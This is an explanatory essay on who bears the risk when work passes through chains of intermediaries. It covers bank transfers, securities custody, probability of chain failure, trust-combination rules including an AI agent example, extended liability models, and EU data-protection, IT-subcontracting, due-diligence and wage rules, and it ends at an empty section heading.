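A refund that has to travel back one bank at a time gets stuck if one of the banks is insolvent. Section 4A-402(e) of Article 4A makes an exception for this case, which the official comment, reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), illustrates. A customer tells Bank A to send money to Bank B by way of Bank C. Bank A pays Bank C, which fails to send the money on and then stops paying its debts. Normally Bank A would have to refund the customer and absorb the loss. But Bank A used Bank C only because the customer told it to, so the customer must still pay Bank A. In return, the customer takes over Bank A's claim against Bank C (subrogation).

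If Bank A had chosen Bank C itself, Bank A would bear the loss. In the gem example, the same rule would make Alice bear the loss from Bob's insolvency if she insisted on Bob, and Xavier bear it if he picked Bob. The rule seems fair when the person who names the delegate has investigated him, but less fair when a customer copies an intermediary's name from an invoice, as customers presumably often do.

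| Rule | A well-chosen correspondent makes a mistake | It becomes insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| New York rule | First bank pays | First bank bears the loss |
| Massachusetts rule, now UCC 4-202 | Customer claims from the correspondent | Customer bears the loss |
| Wire transfers, UCC 4A-402 | First bank refunds the customer | Whoever required its use bears the loss, or else the bank that paid it |

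The exception may well have decided who lost the $310,000. Grain Traders' original instruction had named BCIL as well as Citibank. The Second Circuit was inclined to think that Citibank had paid BCIL by reducing BCIL's debt to it, though the court didn't need to decide the point. If that is right, Citibank could keep BCN's money, BCN could keep Grain Traders' money, and Grain Traders would be left with Citibank's former claim against BCIL, a closed bank in the Bahamas.

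### Shares held through a chain of custodians

Someone who buys shares today usually doesn't appear on the company's register. A broker or investment platform holds the shares for her, a bigger institution may hold them for the broker, and the registered owner is further along the chain. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, examined these chains in *Intermediated securities* (2020).

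English judges apply a "no look through" principle, under which an investor can bring a contract or trust claim only against her own intermediary. If a custodian two steps away loses her shares, she can't sue it for breach of contract or trust, and she can't sue the company that issued the shares for breaking its promises. She could ask her broker to sue the next institution, which could then sue the one after it, but brokers often reserve the right to decide whether to sue. The principle doesn't itself establish the second part of the one-link view, that the broker answers for everyone beyond it. Whether the broker does depends largely on the terms the investor accepted.

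*Secure Capital v Credit Suisse* (2017) shows how this can hurt an investor. Credit Suisse had issued notes, a form of tradable debt, linked to life insurance policies. According to the National Law Review, Bank of New York Mellon was the bearer of the notes and held them for Clearstream, a securities depository in Luxembourg. RBS had an interest through Clearstream, and Secure Capital acquired its interest from RBS. Secure Capital claimed that Credit Suisse had breached a term about misleading statements by failing to disclose information that would have made the notes worthless.

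Secure Capital argued that a Luxembourg statute let it exercise the bearer's rights. The Court of Appeal held that English law governed the contract and that Credit Suisse owed its obligations only to the bearer, according to *Court of Appeal Dismisses Appeal in Secure Capital v Credit Suisse* by 3VB, the winning barristers' chambers. Mondaq's *who can sue for breach of the non payment terms* reports that the documents also required account holders to look solely to Clearstream for their rights under the notes.

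Secure Capital pointed out that if it couldn't sue, nobody could, because Bank of New York Mellon had the contract but no money at stake and so couldn't prove a loss. Lord Justice David Richards replied that the documents could easily have given investors a right to sue if the parties had wanted that. He left open a claim in tort, such as negligence, but the Law Commission thinks an investor would struggle to show that an issuer owed her a duty of care against purely financial loss.

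This is worse than Alice's position. If a gem is lost, Xavier owes Alice for it, and that debt is a loss he can claim from Bob. Nobody suggested that Bank of New York Mellon owed anyone for the fall in the notes' value, so it had no loss of its own to pass on, and the claim failed.

An intermediary with many customers can also be unable to act for any of them. In *Eckerle v Wickeder Westfalenstahl* (2013), investors with more than 5% of a company wanted to challenge its conversion from a public company to a private one. Only a registered holder could do so, and that was the Bank of New York. It had voted some of its shares for the change and some against, as its clients wished. The statute barred anyone who had voted for the change from challenging it, so the bank couldn't do so either. The judge admitted that he wasn't comfortable with the result.

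Parties can avoid this limit by contract. In a 2015 case about Privatbank, the borrower had signed a document making itself directly liable to the ultimate investors if it failed to pay, and the court accepted them as creditors who could vote on a restructuring. The Law Commission doubts that companies routinely do this outside large commercial deals. Some statutes also allow claims against parties further along the chain, including one that lets investors sue over misleading information a company has published.

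The Law Society of Scotland (2019) agreed that the principle may restrict investors who want to sue, but warned that a right to look through the chain would require a wider review of the law. When it announced its paper, the Law Commission (2020) also favoured improving the system over replacing it.

### What certainty and consent are worth

The case for certainty is strongest for the intermediary. The South Carolina Senate's reprint of the comment mentions a failed $27,000 transfer that a company needed to keep a very favourable ship charter. The company claimed more than $2 million. A bank that handles such a payment for a small fee would like to know that strangers can't claim that much from it. But privity deals only with who can sue. The bank's own customer might also claim $2 million, which is why Article 4A separately makes some of these large claims depend on whether the bank had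 notice of the likely damage.

Consent is a good argument when both sides had a real choice. Third National could have offered merely to forward the drafts, and Exchange, itself a bank, could have looked for another bank. The argument is weaker when an investor merely ticks a box on an investment platform. Since 1999, English law has allowed people who are not parties to a contract to enforce some contracts made for their benefit, but the institutions in custody chains usually exclude that right in their contracts with one another. The Law Commission quotes the barrister Richard Salter's complaint that ultimate investors "get the downside of the advantages that this principle confers on others". The drafters of Article 4A evidently had doubts about consent too, since they did not let customers waive the money-back guarantee.

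None of this helps a principal whose next party is insolvent. Suppose Bob carelessly loses Alice's gem and has plenty of money, but Xavier has gone bankrupt. Bob may pay the full $1,000 he owes, but he pays it to Xavier's estate, and Alice has to share it with Xavier's other creditors.

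## The view that a principal bears the risk of every link

Even if Xavier is honest, solvent and willing to pay the full $1,000, Alice still won't have her gem. A contract determines who pays for a failure, but a buyer who wanted the gem for a wedding on Saturday will have to do without it. Anybody in the chain can cause that outcome, so on the second view Alice bears a risk from each of them, including people she has never heard of.

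The gem is a mild example because Alice meant to sell it, so money is almost as good to her. Suppose a hospital hires Xavier to transport a donor kidney, Xavier hires Bob, and Bob leaves the kidney in a warm van. If Xavier's insurer pays everything the hospital and the patient can claim, the hospital's net exposure is zero, but the patient may still die before another kidney is found.

Money can't undo a leak of information either. In *Delegation Risk*, Gooen estimates the expected loss from an AI research assistant made up of three programs. He gives one of them, a summariser, a 0.1% chance of leaking proprietary data at a cost of $50,000, which adds $50 to the expected loss. If the summariser's supplier paid the $50,000, the owner would have its money back, but its competitors would still have the data. If the data concerned the owner's customers, the money might not go to the people whose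 privacy was breached.

A missed deadline is somewhere in between. The company that needed a $27,000 transfer to keep its ship charter suffered a loss that money could in principle compensate for. But refunding the $27,000 wouldn't have come close to covering the loss, and somebody would have had to work out what the charter was worth.

### How failure grows with length

Suppose a job passes through three people who must all do their part, and each fails 3% of the time, independently of the others. The first succeeds in 97% of cases, the second in 97% of those, and the third in 97% of what remains.

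chance of failure = 1 − (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97) = 1 − 0.913 = 8.7%

If each of n links fails independently with probability p, the chance that the chain fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 3% a link, a chain of ten fails 26% of the time, and a chain of 23 fails slightly more often than it succeeds. Adding 3% for each of three links gives 9%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts jobs that two people would each have ruined.

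A common cause of failure lowers the 8.7%. If the three people always fail on the same days, the chain fails only 3% of the time. If they never fail on the same day, it fails 9% of the time. Unless Alice knows how the failures are connected, she can say only that the chain's failure rate is between 3% and 9%. Suppose that one percentage point of each person's 3% comes from a storm that stops all three. The chain then fails 6.9% of the time. The storm wastes fewer jobs than three separate mishaps would, because failures on the same day ruin only one job.

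This holds only if each person's 3% already includes the risk from the storm. If Alice worked out the 3% from a year of good weather, she has to add that risk, and the figure rises to 9.6%.

Common causes do much more harm to backups. Suppose Alice sends one copy of a document with each of two couriers, and each courier fails 3% of the time. If they fail independently, she loses both copies 0.09% of the time. If a shared storm accounts for one percentage point of each courier's 3%, she loses both about 1.04% of the time, more than eleven times as often.

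The formula also assumes that nobody gets a second try. Political scientists have discussed the same multiplication for government programmes, which often need approval from many officials. Pressman and Wildavsky compared carrying out a policy to multiplying probabilities. A programme that needs 30 approvals, each 97% likely, has only a 40% chance of getting them all. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, revisited the analogy using other parts of probability theory and was much more optimistic, partly because officials who refuse may agree later. If every refusal in this example led to one more hearing with the same odds, the programme's chance would rise from 40% to 97%. A second try is only possible after some failures, so Alice can try again if Bob's van won't start but not if he drops the gem in a river.

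### Four ways to combine trust

Gooen often describes a link with a trust score between 0 and 1 instead of a failure rate. *Risk Inheritance Algorithms* gives four rules for calculating how much Alice should trust Bob if she trusts Xavier at 0.8 and Xavier trusts Bob at 0.7, and each rule gives a different answer.

The choice of rule can make a large practical difference. Gooen's *Risk Inheritance Calculator* includes a chain that runs from a human to an AI orchestrator to a code generator to working code, with trust scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70. The paper also lists the supervision needed for each range of scores. Gooen calculates only the product for this chain, but the other rules would lead to quite different advice.

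| Rule | Two links | Three links | Supervision for the three-link chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.56 | 0.53 | Active human oversight |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | Extra logging and periodic review |
| Harmonic mean | 0.75 | 0.80 | Standard monitoring |
| Product with a 10% discount | 0.50 | 0.39 | Should not operate autonomously |

The discounted figure for three links takes off 10% at each link. A menu choice could therefore determine whether the same software runs with ordinary monitoring or does not run on its own at all.

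Gooen says in *Core Concepts* that the right rule depends on what "trust" means. This is true, but settling on a meaning greatly narrows the choice of rule. Suppose that trust is the probability that a person does their part. Xavier and Bob can't both succeed more often than Bob does, so the probability that both succeed is at most 0.70. Xavier fails 20% of the time and Bob 30%, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.50, and the probability that both succeed is at least 0.50.

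The product, 0.56, is correct if the failures are independent. It is also correct without independence if 0.7 is Bob's success rate on the jobs where Xavier has done his part. That rate is often easier to find, because Bob attempts only those jobs.

The minimum, 0.70, is correct only if Xavier never fails on a job that Bob would have completed. Treating a chain as only as strong as its weakest link therefore gives the most optimistic answer consistent with the two scores, even though the saying sounds like a warning.

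The discounted product is harder to interpret because Gooen describes the 10% vaguely, as an allowance for overhead and uncertainty. The product could be a probability if the 10% stood for something specific, such as the chance that Xavier garbles the instructions when he hands over the job. In his two-link example, Gooen applies the discount once and gets 0.504. A formula in *Core Concepts* appears to apply it once per link, which would give 0.45. Since 0.45 is below the 0.50 floor, it must include some failure that the two trust scores left out. Gooen also recommends the plain product for safety-critical systems as the "most conservative" rule, even though the discounted one is lower.

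The harmonic mean can't be the probability that both succeed, because 0.747 is above the 0.70 ceiling. Gooen suggests it in the calculator as a compromise between the product, which he considers too pessimistic, and the minimum, which he considers too optimistic. But a harmonic mean is never lower than its smallest input, so it is at least as optimistic as the minimum. It also doesn't account for the length of the chain. Ten links at 0.8 have a harmonic mean of 0.8, while their product is 0.11.

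In *Trust Modeling and Evaluation for Ad Hoc Networks*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2004) studied networks of mobile devices that forward one another's messages. One of their axioms is that passing trust along a chain can't increase it. If Alice relies on Xavier's trust in Bob, she should trust Bob no more than she trusts Xavier and no more than Xavier trusts Bob. The harmonic mean violates this axiom, and there seems to be no good reason to use it for a chain.

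### What the 19% means

Gooen applies the product rule to the research assistant in *Delegation Risk*. The human trusts the coordinator at 0.95, and the coordinator trusts the deployer at 0.85, so the product is 0.8075. He concludes that the human bears about 19% of the potential damage from the deployer.

This doesn't follow. If the scores are independent probabilities of success, 0.8075 is the chance that both programs do their part, and the other 19% is the chance that at least one doesn't. That 19% measures how often something goes wrong, not how much of the damage anyone bears. If the deployer installs malicious code and causes a $1 million breach, the owner has a $1 million breach, not a $192,500 one. The owner might bear only 19% of the cost if a supplier had agreed to cover the rest, but that would depend on the agreement, not on how far the human trusts the coordinator.

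Taking 19% of the deployer's expected loss would be no better, because that loss already accounts for the deployer's unreliability. Gooen gives the deployer a 5% chance of releasing buggy code, at a cost of $20,000, and a 0.01% chance of releasing malicious code, at a cost of $1 million, for a total expected loss of $1,100. These probabilities are also hard to reconcile with a trust score of 0.85, since a program that fails about 5% of the time should score about 0.95. Gooen drops the 19% almost immediately and charges the whole $1,100 against the owner's monthly budget of $2,000, which is correct as a measure of gross exposure.

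### Trusting someone to choose

Alice trusts Xavier to choose a courier, while Xavier trusts Bob to carry a gem. We have so far scored these as the same sort of trust, but some computer scientists call the first "referral" trust and the second "functional" trust. Many excellent couriers would be bad at hiring couriers. Josang and Pope remark in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity* that passing trust along is common in everyday life but can be hard to model formally. The difference between referral and functional trust is part of the difficulty.

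Sun and colleagues treat recommending a device and forwarding a message as separate actions, each with its own probability. They also allow for a bad recommendation that happens to turn out well:

chance of success = (chance of a good choice × success after a good choice) + (chance of a bad choice × success after a bad choice)

If the probability of a good choice is 0.8 and the probability of success after one is 0.7, the first part is 0.56, as the product rule gives. The second part depends on how often a badly chosen delegate succeeds. Sun and colleagues assume that a recommender who is right only half the time tells the principal nothing and should leave her at even odds. Under that assumption, a badly chosen delegate succeeds with probability 0.3, which adds 0.06 and brings the total to 0.62.

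The product rule assumes that every careless choice of courier loses the gems. That may suit networks where some devices send false information, but it is too pessimistic for most trades. Suppose Xavier uses a regular courier, who succeeds 97% of the time, for 80% of jobs, and a stranger, who succeeds 90% of the time, for the other 20%. Alice's gems then arrive 95.6% of the time, while the product rule gives 77.6%.

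Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, raised a more basic objection to letting trust pass down a chain, which is that one person could add to another's trust assumptions without her consent. Suppose Alice knows a courier called Rob and thinks he is a thief. If trust carried over automatically, Xavier could make Alice trust Rob just by trusting him, and she might not find out until the gem was gone.

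Christianson (2013) distinguishes trust from reliance in *Living in an Impossible World*. If Alice relies on Xavier and Xavier relies on Rob, then Alice relies on Rob, whether she knows it or not. That doesn't mean she trusts him, and trust can fail to carry over even when everyone behaves well.

In Christianson's example, a man recommends his garage to a friend because it has always looked after him. He gets good service because the mechanic fancies him, and his friend gets a worse deal. The man was right to trust the mechanic and was honest with his friend, but his experience did not show how the mechanic would treat her. Bob might likewise take great care for a manager who sends him work every week, and much less for a stranger the manager refers to him.

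Trust can pass along a chain when it is only trust that somebody will pay. Christianson notes that Alice may be willing to trust a person because her insurer will accept liability for what he does, and that if people underwrite one another in this way, the resulting kind of trust passes along a chain. Credit networks work on the same principle. Xavier's $1,000 can replace Bob's, but Xavier's skill at choosing couriers can't replace Bob's skill at carrying gems.

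### When an intermediary makes the chain safer

An intermediary can catch other people's mistakes, but the 8.7% calculation counts each extra person only as one more chance to fail. Suppose Bob fails 3% of the time, and Xavier catches 80% of those failures before they do harm but ruins 0.5% of jobs himself. Bob's uncaught failures come to 0.6%, and Xavier's own bring the total to about 1.1%. The expected loss on the gem falls from $30 to $11, whereas in Gooen's balance sheets it rose to $33 because Xavier caught nothing.

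Xavier makes the chain safer if the failures he prevents outnumber the ones he causes:

Bob's failure rate × share that Xavier catches > Xavier's own failure rate

With these figures, Xavier has to catch more than about one in six of Bob's failures. That share rises as Bob becomes more reliable. If Bob failed only 0.5% of the time, Xavier would have to catch every failure to break even.

A second manager helps less than the first. If she also catches 80% of the mistakes that reach her and adds 0.5% of her own, the failure rate falls from 1.1% to about 0.7%. Adding more such managers never brings it below about 0.6%, because the last one's mistakes always get through. If the second manager misses every mistake of Bob's that Xavier missed and can catch only Xavier's own, the failure rate rises to 1.2%, slightly higher than with Xavier alone.

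Gooen gives the research assistant a verifier that catches 99% of malicious code, which cuts the expected loss from such code from $100 to $1. He reports that the system's total expected loss falls from $1,770 to $671, but the correct total is $1,671. His figure leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code. That would be right only if the verifier also caught every bug, which he doesn't claim.

Filters can also stop good work. In the calculator, Gooen requires an action to pass two verifiers, each with a score of 0.8, and gives the pair a score of 0.96. If the verifiers err independently, 0.96 is the chance that at least one stops a bad action. But if each also approves only 80% of good actions, 64% of good actions pass both.

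Most importantly, Xavier can catch a failure only while he can still act on it. He can send a drunk courier home or notice that a parcel has the wrong address. If he first learns of a theft the next morning, it is too late to stop it, although he can still pay for the loss.

### Paying for failures and preventing them

Both views can be right about the same gem, because the one-link view is mainly about who pays for a loss and the every-link view is mainly about what happens to the gem. Alice can accept the every-link view without investigating every link. Xavier's record already reflects his couriers, and if it covers thousands of similar deliveries, she doesn't need to multiply the success rates of the separate links. A short record is much weaker evidence, since a manager who loses 3% of his parcels still has about a one in twenty chance of losing none of his first hundred. For rare and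 serious failures, she may have to look at the separate links because nobody has seen enough complete deliveries to judge the chain as a whole.

The difference between the views matters most when Alice has to choose between managers. Suppose Xavier's deliveries fail 3.3% of the time and he always pays for the loss in full, while his rival Yolanda's fail 1.1% of the time and she never pays anything. For a $1,000 gem, Alice expects to lose nothing with Xavier and $11 with Yolanda, so at equal fees she should hire Xavier. A hospital sending out 1,000 kidneys would expect to lose 33 with Xavier and 11 with Yolanda, so it should hire Yolanda. If Alice preferred Yolanda, she could buy insurance from Carol to cover any missing gems. The hospital couldn't use insurance to make up for hiring Xavier, because a policy wouldn't save the 22 additional kidneys it would expect to lose.

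## The view that the law should make the first principal answer for the whole chain

Recourse and insurance protect Alice, but neither helps a cyclist whom Bob knocks down on his way to deliver the gem. The cyclist has no contract with anybody in the chain. If Bob has $20 and no insurance, she will bear nearly all the cost of her injuries. On the third view, she should be able to claim from Alice, who started the chain.

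Alice did nothing careless, so the view needs an argument, and the argument is stronger for waste disposal than for gems. Suppose a chemical company pays hauliers to take away drums of solvent. One load in a hundred spills, and a spill costs the neighbours $300,000, so each load carries an expected loss of $3,000. A haulier who could pay for a spill has to add that $3,000 to his ordinary costs of $2,000, so he charges $5,000. A haulier whose only asset is a $50,000 truck can't lose more than the truck, so he adds only $500 and charges $2,500.

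The company saves $2,500 a load by hiring the second haulier, and the neighbours bear an average of $2,500 a load in damage he can't cover. The company profits from the work, sets the terms and picks the haulier, and it gets a lower price by picking one who is judgment-proof. If the law made the company pay whatever the haulier couldn't, the saving would disappear. The company would then prefer the richer haulier if he spilled even slightly less often.

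A haulier with few assets would probably take too little care, since people with too little to lose tend to do so, as Shavell (2005) explains. Such hauliers may be common. Hiriart and Martimort (2006), in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, remark that firms in environmentally risky trades are often small because they shelter their assets from claims. A 1980 US law known as CERCLA lets the government recover the cost of cleaning up a polluted site from a wide range of parties, including the site's owners and operators, the transporters, and anyone who arranged for the disposal. A chemical company that hires a haulier to dispose of its waste therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the haulier.

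### When hiring a contractor is a defence

The common law starts from the opposite position. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work, but someone who hires an independent contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. If an electrician drops a drill on a passer-by, the passer-by must claim from the electrician. The homeowner is liable only for her own carelessness, such as hiring someone obviously incompetent. The usual justification is that the contractor controls the work, so he can take precautions, buy insurance and include the cost of both in his price. But the haulier with one truck doesn't take precautions, buy insurance or raise his price to cover damage he can't pay for.

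Courts make exceptions by declaring some duties non-delegable. The principal may hand over the work, but she remains liable if the contractor does it carelessly. In 2000, Annie Woodland, a ten-year-old pupil, suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. An outside contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court decided that the education authority, Essex County Council, owed her a non-delegable duty, so it would be liable if the teacher or the lifeguard had been negligent.

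Lord Sumption said that such a duty arises only if the injured person is vulnerable or dependent, is already in the defendant's care, and has no say in whether the defendant does the job itself or hires someone. The contractor must also have been careless in the very task that the defendant took on. Annie Woodland, a child who couldn't choose her own lifeguard, met these conditions. The cyclist wouldn't meet them, because she was never in Alice's care.

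Other non-delegable duties protect strangers. In 1968, the California Supreme Court decided the case of a driver whose brakes failed because a garage had botched an overhaul three months earlier. She had no reason to suspect a fault, but the court held her liable to the people she hit because a driver can't pass the duty to maintain her brakes to a mechanic. She could seek the money from the mechanic afterwards. The ruling gave the victims a second person to claim from, but it may not have made the roads safer, because the driver had already done what a careful owner does.

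### Why making a bank pay can cause more accidents

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found that making the richer party liable could make the poorer one more careless. The chemical company example assumes this won't happen. American courts had begun to hold banks responsible for pollution by their borrowers. In 1986, for example, a court made Maryland Bank and Trust pay for a clean-up because the bank had become the effective owner of a polluted site. Pitchford's model has a potential victim, a firm whose owner may be judgment-proof, and a lender who can't observe how careful the owner is.

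In an invented example, a waste firm makes a profit of $100,000 after repaying its bank loan, and its owner has no other money. An accident would cause $500,000 of damage. If the firm must pay its $100,000 toward the damage and the bank pays none of the rest, avoiding an accident saves the owner $100,000. Suppose this makes him careful enough to keep the chance of an accident at 10%.

Now suppose that the bank must pay the remaining $400,000. Its expected cost is $40,000, which it has to recover from the firm because it competes with other banks and was only breaking even. The firm will have nothing left after an accident, so the bank must charge it an extra $44,400 in the years without one. The owner now keeps about $55,600 if there is no accident and still keeps nothing if there is one.

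He has less to gain from avoiding an accident, so he takes less care. If the chance of an accident rises to 12%, the bank has to charge about $54,500, which leaves him only $45,500 to protect and gives him a reason to take even less care. There are more victims as a result, though they get full compensation.

The best rule in Pitchford's model is partial liability, set at an amount the owner can effectively cover from the firm's profit and his own wealth, which is $100,000 in the example. Pitchford also considers requiring owners to put a minimum amount of their own money into the firm. This can be just as efficient, although the lender may contribute less to the victim.

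The result depends heavily on the bank being unable to see how carefully the firm handles its waste and having no profit to spare. If the bank could see this, it could make precautions a condition of the loan, and it would want to because it would be paying for the accidents. In his 2001 reply to two comments on his article, Pitchford accepted that the perverse effect is weaker when creditors are wealthy and have bargaining power.

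### Why making a powerful client pay can prevent them

Hiriart and Martimort study the case in which the principal does have bargaining power. The principal could be a bank, a parent company, or a producer that hires a contractor to store or carry its waste. The contractor has no money, and neither the principal nor the regulator can see how careful he is. The regulator can reward him for avoiding accidents and fine him after one, but a fine is useless if he can't pay it.

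Suppose, in a simple version of the model, that the regulator pays the contractor a $90,000 bonus for every year without an accident. Each percentage point that he adds to the chance of a safe year by taking more care raises his expected bonus by $900, but costs him more than the one before. Going from 44% to 45% costs him about $450, and going from 89% to 90% costs about $900, so he stops at 90%.

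A dominant client can spoil this by taking some of the bonus for itself, which it can do by paying the contractor $45,000 less in safe years than in years with an accident.

| | Client leaves the bonus alone | Client takes half |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's gain from a safe year | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| Chance of a safe year | 90% | 45% |
| Contractor's average profit after the cost of care | $40,500 | $10,125 |
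| Client's average gain from the bonus | none | $20,250 |

The client ends up $20,250 better off, while the chance of an accident rises from 10% to 55%. Because the client doesn't pay for accidents, it has no reason to leave the contractor with enough money to make care worthwhile. Hiriart and Martimort call it surprising that a principal would pay less for a good year, and note that such a contract could be hard to detect because there may be innocent reasons for paying the contractor more in the same years.

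To get back to 90%, the regulator has to make a safe year worth $180,000 more than an accident, because the client will still take half. It could do this entirely with bonuses, but much of the money would end up with the client. Hiriart and Martimort therefore use a larger fine after an accident. The contractor can't pay it, so it falls on the client, which gives the client its own reason to want safe years. In the example, the regulator can restore the 90% without leaving the client a windfall only if the client has at least $81,000 to lose on top of what the contractor's work is worth to it. With a poorer client, the regulator has to accept more accidents or let the client keep some of the money.

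Extended liability does nothing useful in two other versions of the model. If the contractor holds the bargaining power, he keeps the value of the deal and can pay a moderate fine out of it, so the regulator doesn't need the client's money. If the regulator can dictate what the client pays the contractor, it can forbid the client to interfere with the bonus. Hiriart and Martimort think regulators can seldom dictate these payments, because they often don't know who a firm's commercial partners are and lack the expertise to audit their contracts.

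The two models differ mainly in who has money to spare. A bank that is only breaking even passes the cost of liability to its borrower, who becomes less careful, whereas a client with a large profit can absorb some of it. A retailer that dictates prices to its workshops is more like the client, so the models support holding the retailer liable for the workshops, but not making every solvent party connected to an accident pay in full.

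Hiriart and Martimort rely on the principle that it doesn't matter whether the regulator fines the client or the contractor, because the contract between the two parties can move the cost from one to the other. Pommey argues that this principle fails when the contractor may be unable to pay, and that the penalty should then fall entirely on the client.

All of this comes from theoretical models, which treat an accident as something that either happens or doesn't. Hiriart and Martimort report that Lewis and Sappington found extended liability more valuable when accidents could vary in size. The basic models also leave out chains with several intermediaries, each of whom might take part of the next one's reward for being careful.

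### Data protection

European lawmakers have made some parties liable for failures further down the chain and required some to identify who is further down the chain. These two duties are easy to confuse, and several rules place one on the party at the top and the other on someone lower down.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the European Union. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and a company that handles it on the controller's behalf is a processor. Suppose a clinic keeps its appointments in a booking company's software, the booking company rents servers from a hosting firm, and the hosting firm pays another firm to make backups. The clinic is the controller, the booking company is its processor, and the other two are sub-processors.

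Under Article 28(4), the booking company remains fully liable to the clinic if a sub-processor fails in its data protection duties. This is the one-link rule, with the booking company in Xavier's place. Article 82 separately lets patients claim compensation for their whole loss from any controller or processor that bears some responsibility for it.

Article 28 is less clear about what the clinic has to know. The Danish regulator asked whether a controller must identify everyone in the chain or only the first line of sub-processors. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024). The Board said the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor available at all times, however low the risk. The booking company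 should supply these details and keep them up to date without being asked.

The Board concedes that Article 28 does not state this explicitly, and justifies it by other duties in the GDPR. A patient who asks who has received her data is normally entitled to actual names, and a clinic can't respond quickly to a leak at the backup firm if it doesn't know that firm exists. The Board also mentions the case where one processor is insolvent or unreachable. The clinic then has to contact the next processor directly, and its claim under Article 28(4) may be worthless.

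The controller has to know the names of everyone in the chain and verify that they all offer sufficient guarantees, although the checks can be lighter where the risk is low. It may rely on information from its processor and need not routinely ask for the contracts between sub-processors. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, still thought the opinion appeared to impose significant additional burdens on controllers.

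### Banks and their IT subcontractors

Financial firms had a similar dispute over the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law meant to keep them running when their computer systems fail. The European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, had to draft detailed rules on IT subcontracting. Article 5 of their draft, submitted in July 2024, covered how a financial firm should monitor the chain of subcontractors behind a critical service. The law firm Dillon Eustace reports in *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA* that the draft let the financial firm rely on information from its IT provider where appropriate.

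The European Commission rejected the draft on 21 January 2025, four days after financial firms had to start complying with DORA, as Bird & Bird noted in *European Commission rejects DORA RTS on Subcontracting*. The Commission objected that monitoring the chain went beyond the Authorities' power under DORA to specify the conditions for subcontracting. It left open whether monitoring was a good idea. In March, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), in *ESAs Opinion on the rejection of the RTS on subcontracting under DORA*, accepted the deletion of the monitoring provisions and reminded firms that DORA still contained provisions on subcontractors.

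The final rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), took effect in July 2025. They omit the disputed article but keep much of the second view. Before a bank lets a provider subcontract a critical service, it must make sure the provider can identify all the relevant subcontractors and name them to the bank. The subcontractors must give the bank and its regulators the same rights of access and inspection as the provider does. The bank must also assess what would happen if a subcontractor failed, and whether too much depends on one supplier.

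The bank's contract must make the provider responsible for its subcontractors' work and require it to monitor them. The provider must announce any important change in advance, and may go ahead only if the bank approves or lets the notice period pass without objecting. If the provider ignores an objection, the bank can have a right to end the contract. The bank can use the provider's own risk assessments, but doing so doesn't reduce its final responsibility to comply with the law.

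In the gem example, Xavier would have to tell Alice before he replaced Bob and give her time to refuse. He would also have to keep deliveries going if Bob dropped out. Alice would still have her claim against Xavier, but her regulator wouldn't accept that claim as an excuse for knowing nothing about Bob.

### The argument over direct partners

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires very large companies to look for and deal with human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The original text covered indirect as well as direct suppliers, and required member states to let victims claim compensation from a company whose own failure to carry out these duties had harmed them. But a company wasn't liable for damage caused by its business partners alone, so even in its strongest form the directive didn't make a company answer for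 everything done in its supply chain.

In February 2025, the Commission proposed to limit full assessments to direct partners, unless a company had plausible information suggesting a problem further down the chain. Supporters wanted to save companies from mapping thousands of suppliers and to spare small suppliers from repeated questionnaires. The obvious objection was that a clothing brand's direct supplier may be a respectable trading company, while the dangerous work happens in a workshop two links further down. A brand that learned nothing about the workshop would have no plausible information that required it to look further.

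The amending directive, adopted in February 2026, doesn't contain the limit. A company starts with a broad review, based on information it can reasonably obtain, and then examines the parts of its chain where serious harm is most likely. If several areas seem equally bad, it may begin with its direct partners. Lawmakers made concessions in other areas by restricting the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and by removing the common EU rule on compensation, which leaves victims to rely on national law.

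Companies don't have to comply until July 2029, so as of late 2026 there is no record of how the duties work in practice. The revised directive requires companies to find out what happens far down the chain, but it no longer guarantees that the company at the top will pay a victim at the far end.

### Unpaid wages

Wage laws, by contrast, make a contractor pay wages that another employer failed to pay, without first requiring the contractor to know who the workers are. Directive 2014/67 protects posted workers, whose employers send them temporarily to another EU country. Under Article 12, a posted construction worker must be able to claim unpaid minimum wages from the contractor directly above his employer. Member states may extend this liability to other industries or further up the chain, and may excuse a contractor that carried out proper checks. They may also replace liability with other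 effective enforcement measures.

Suppose a property developer hires a general contractor, who hires a bricklaying firm, which hires a small labour supplier. The supplier fails to pay its workers. The minimum rule lets the workers claim from the bricklaying firm. If that firm has no money either, the rule gives them no claim against the general contractor.

German law goes further by requiring a business that subcontracts its own obligations to guarantee the net minimum wages of workers throughout the chain below it. A worker can claim from that business without suing his employer first. In the example, the general contractor would therefore have to pay even if it had chosen the bricklaying firm carefully, which gives it a reason to be suspicious of a bid too low to cover the wages.

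But the guarantee does not extend to the developer. In 2019, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on a claim from a worker who had helped to build a shopping centre in Berlin. A subcontractor had failed to pay him even after he won a judgment against it, and the general contractor was insolvent, so he claimed from the company that had commissioned the building. The court held that the guarantee applies to businesses that pass on work they have promised to do for somebody else. The company was therefore not liable, even though it had started the chain, because it had only ordered a building for itself.

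| Rule | Who pays when a lower link fails | What the first principal has to know |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | First processor, to the controller | Who every processor is |
| DORA | IT provider remains responsible to the financial firm | The subcontractors behind critical services |
| Due diligence directive, as amended | Left to national law | Where serious harm is likely |
| Directive 2014/67 | In construction, the contractor directly above the employer | Nothing specific |
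| German wage guarantee | Any contractor above the employer, but not the client | Nothing specific |

None of these rules makes the first principal pay automatically for every failure in the chain.

### Cost, duplication and withdrawal
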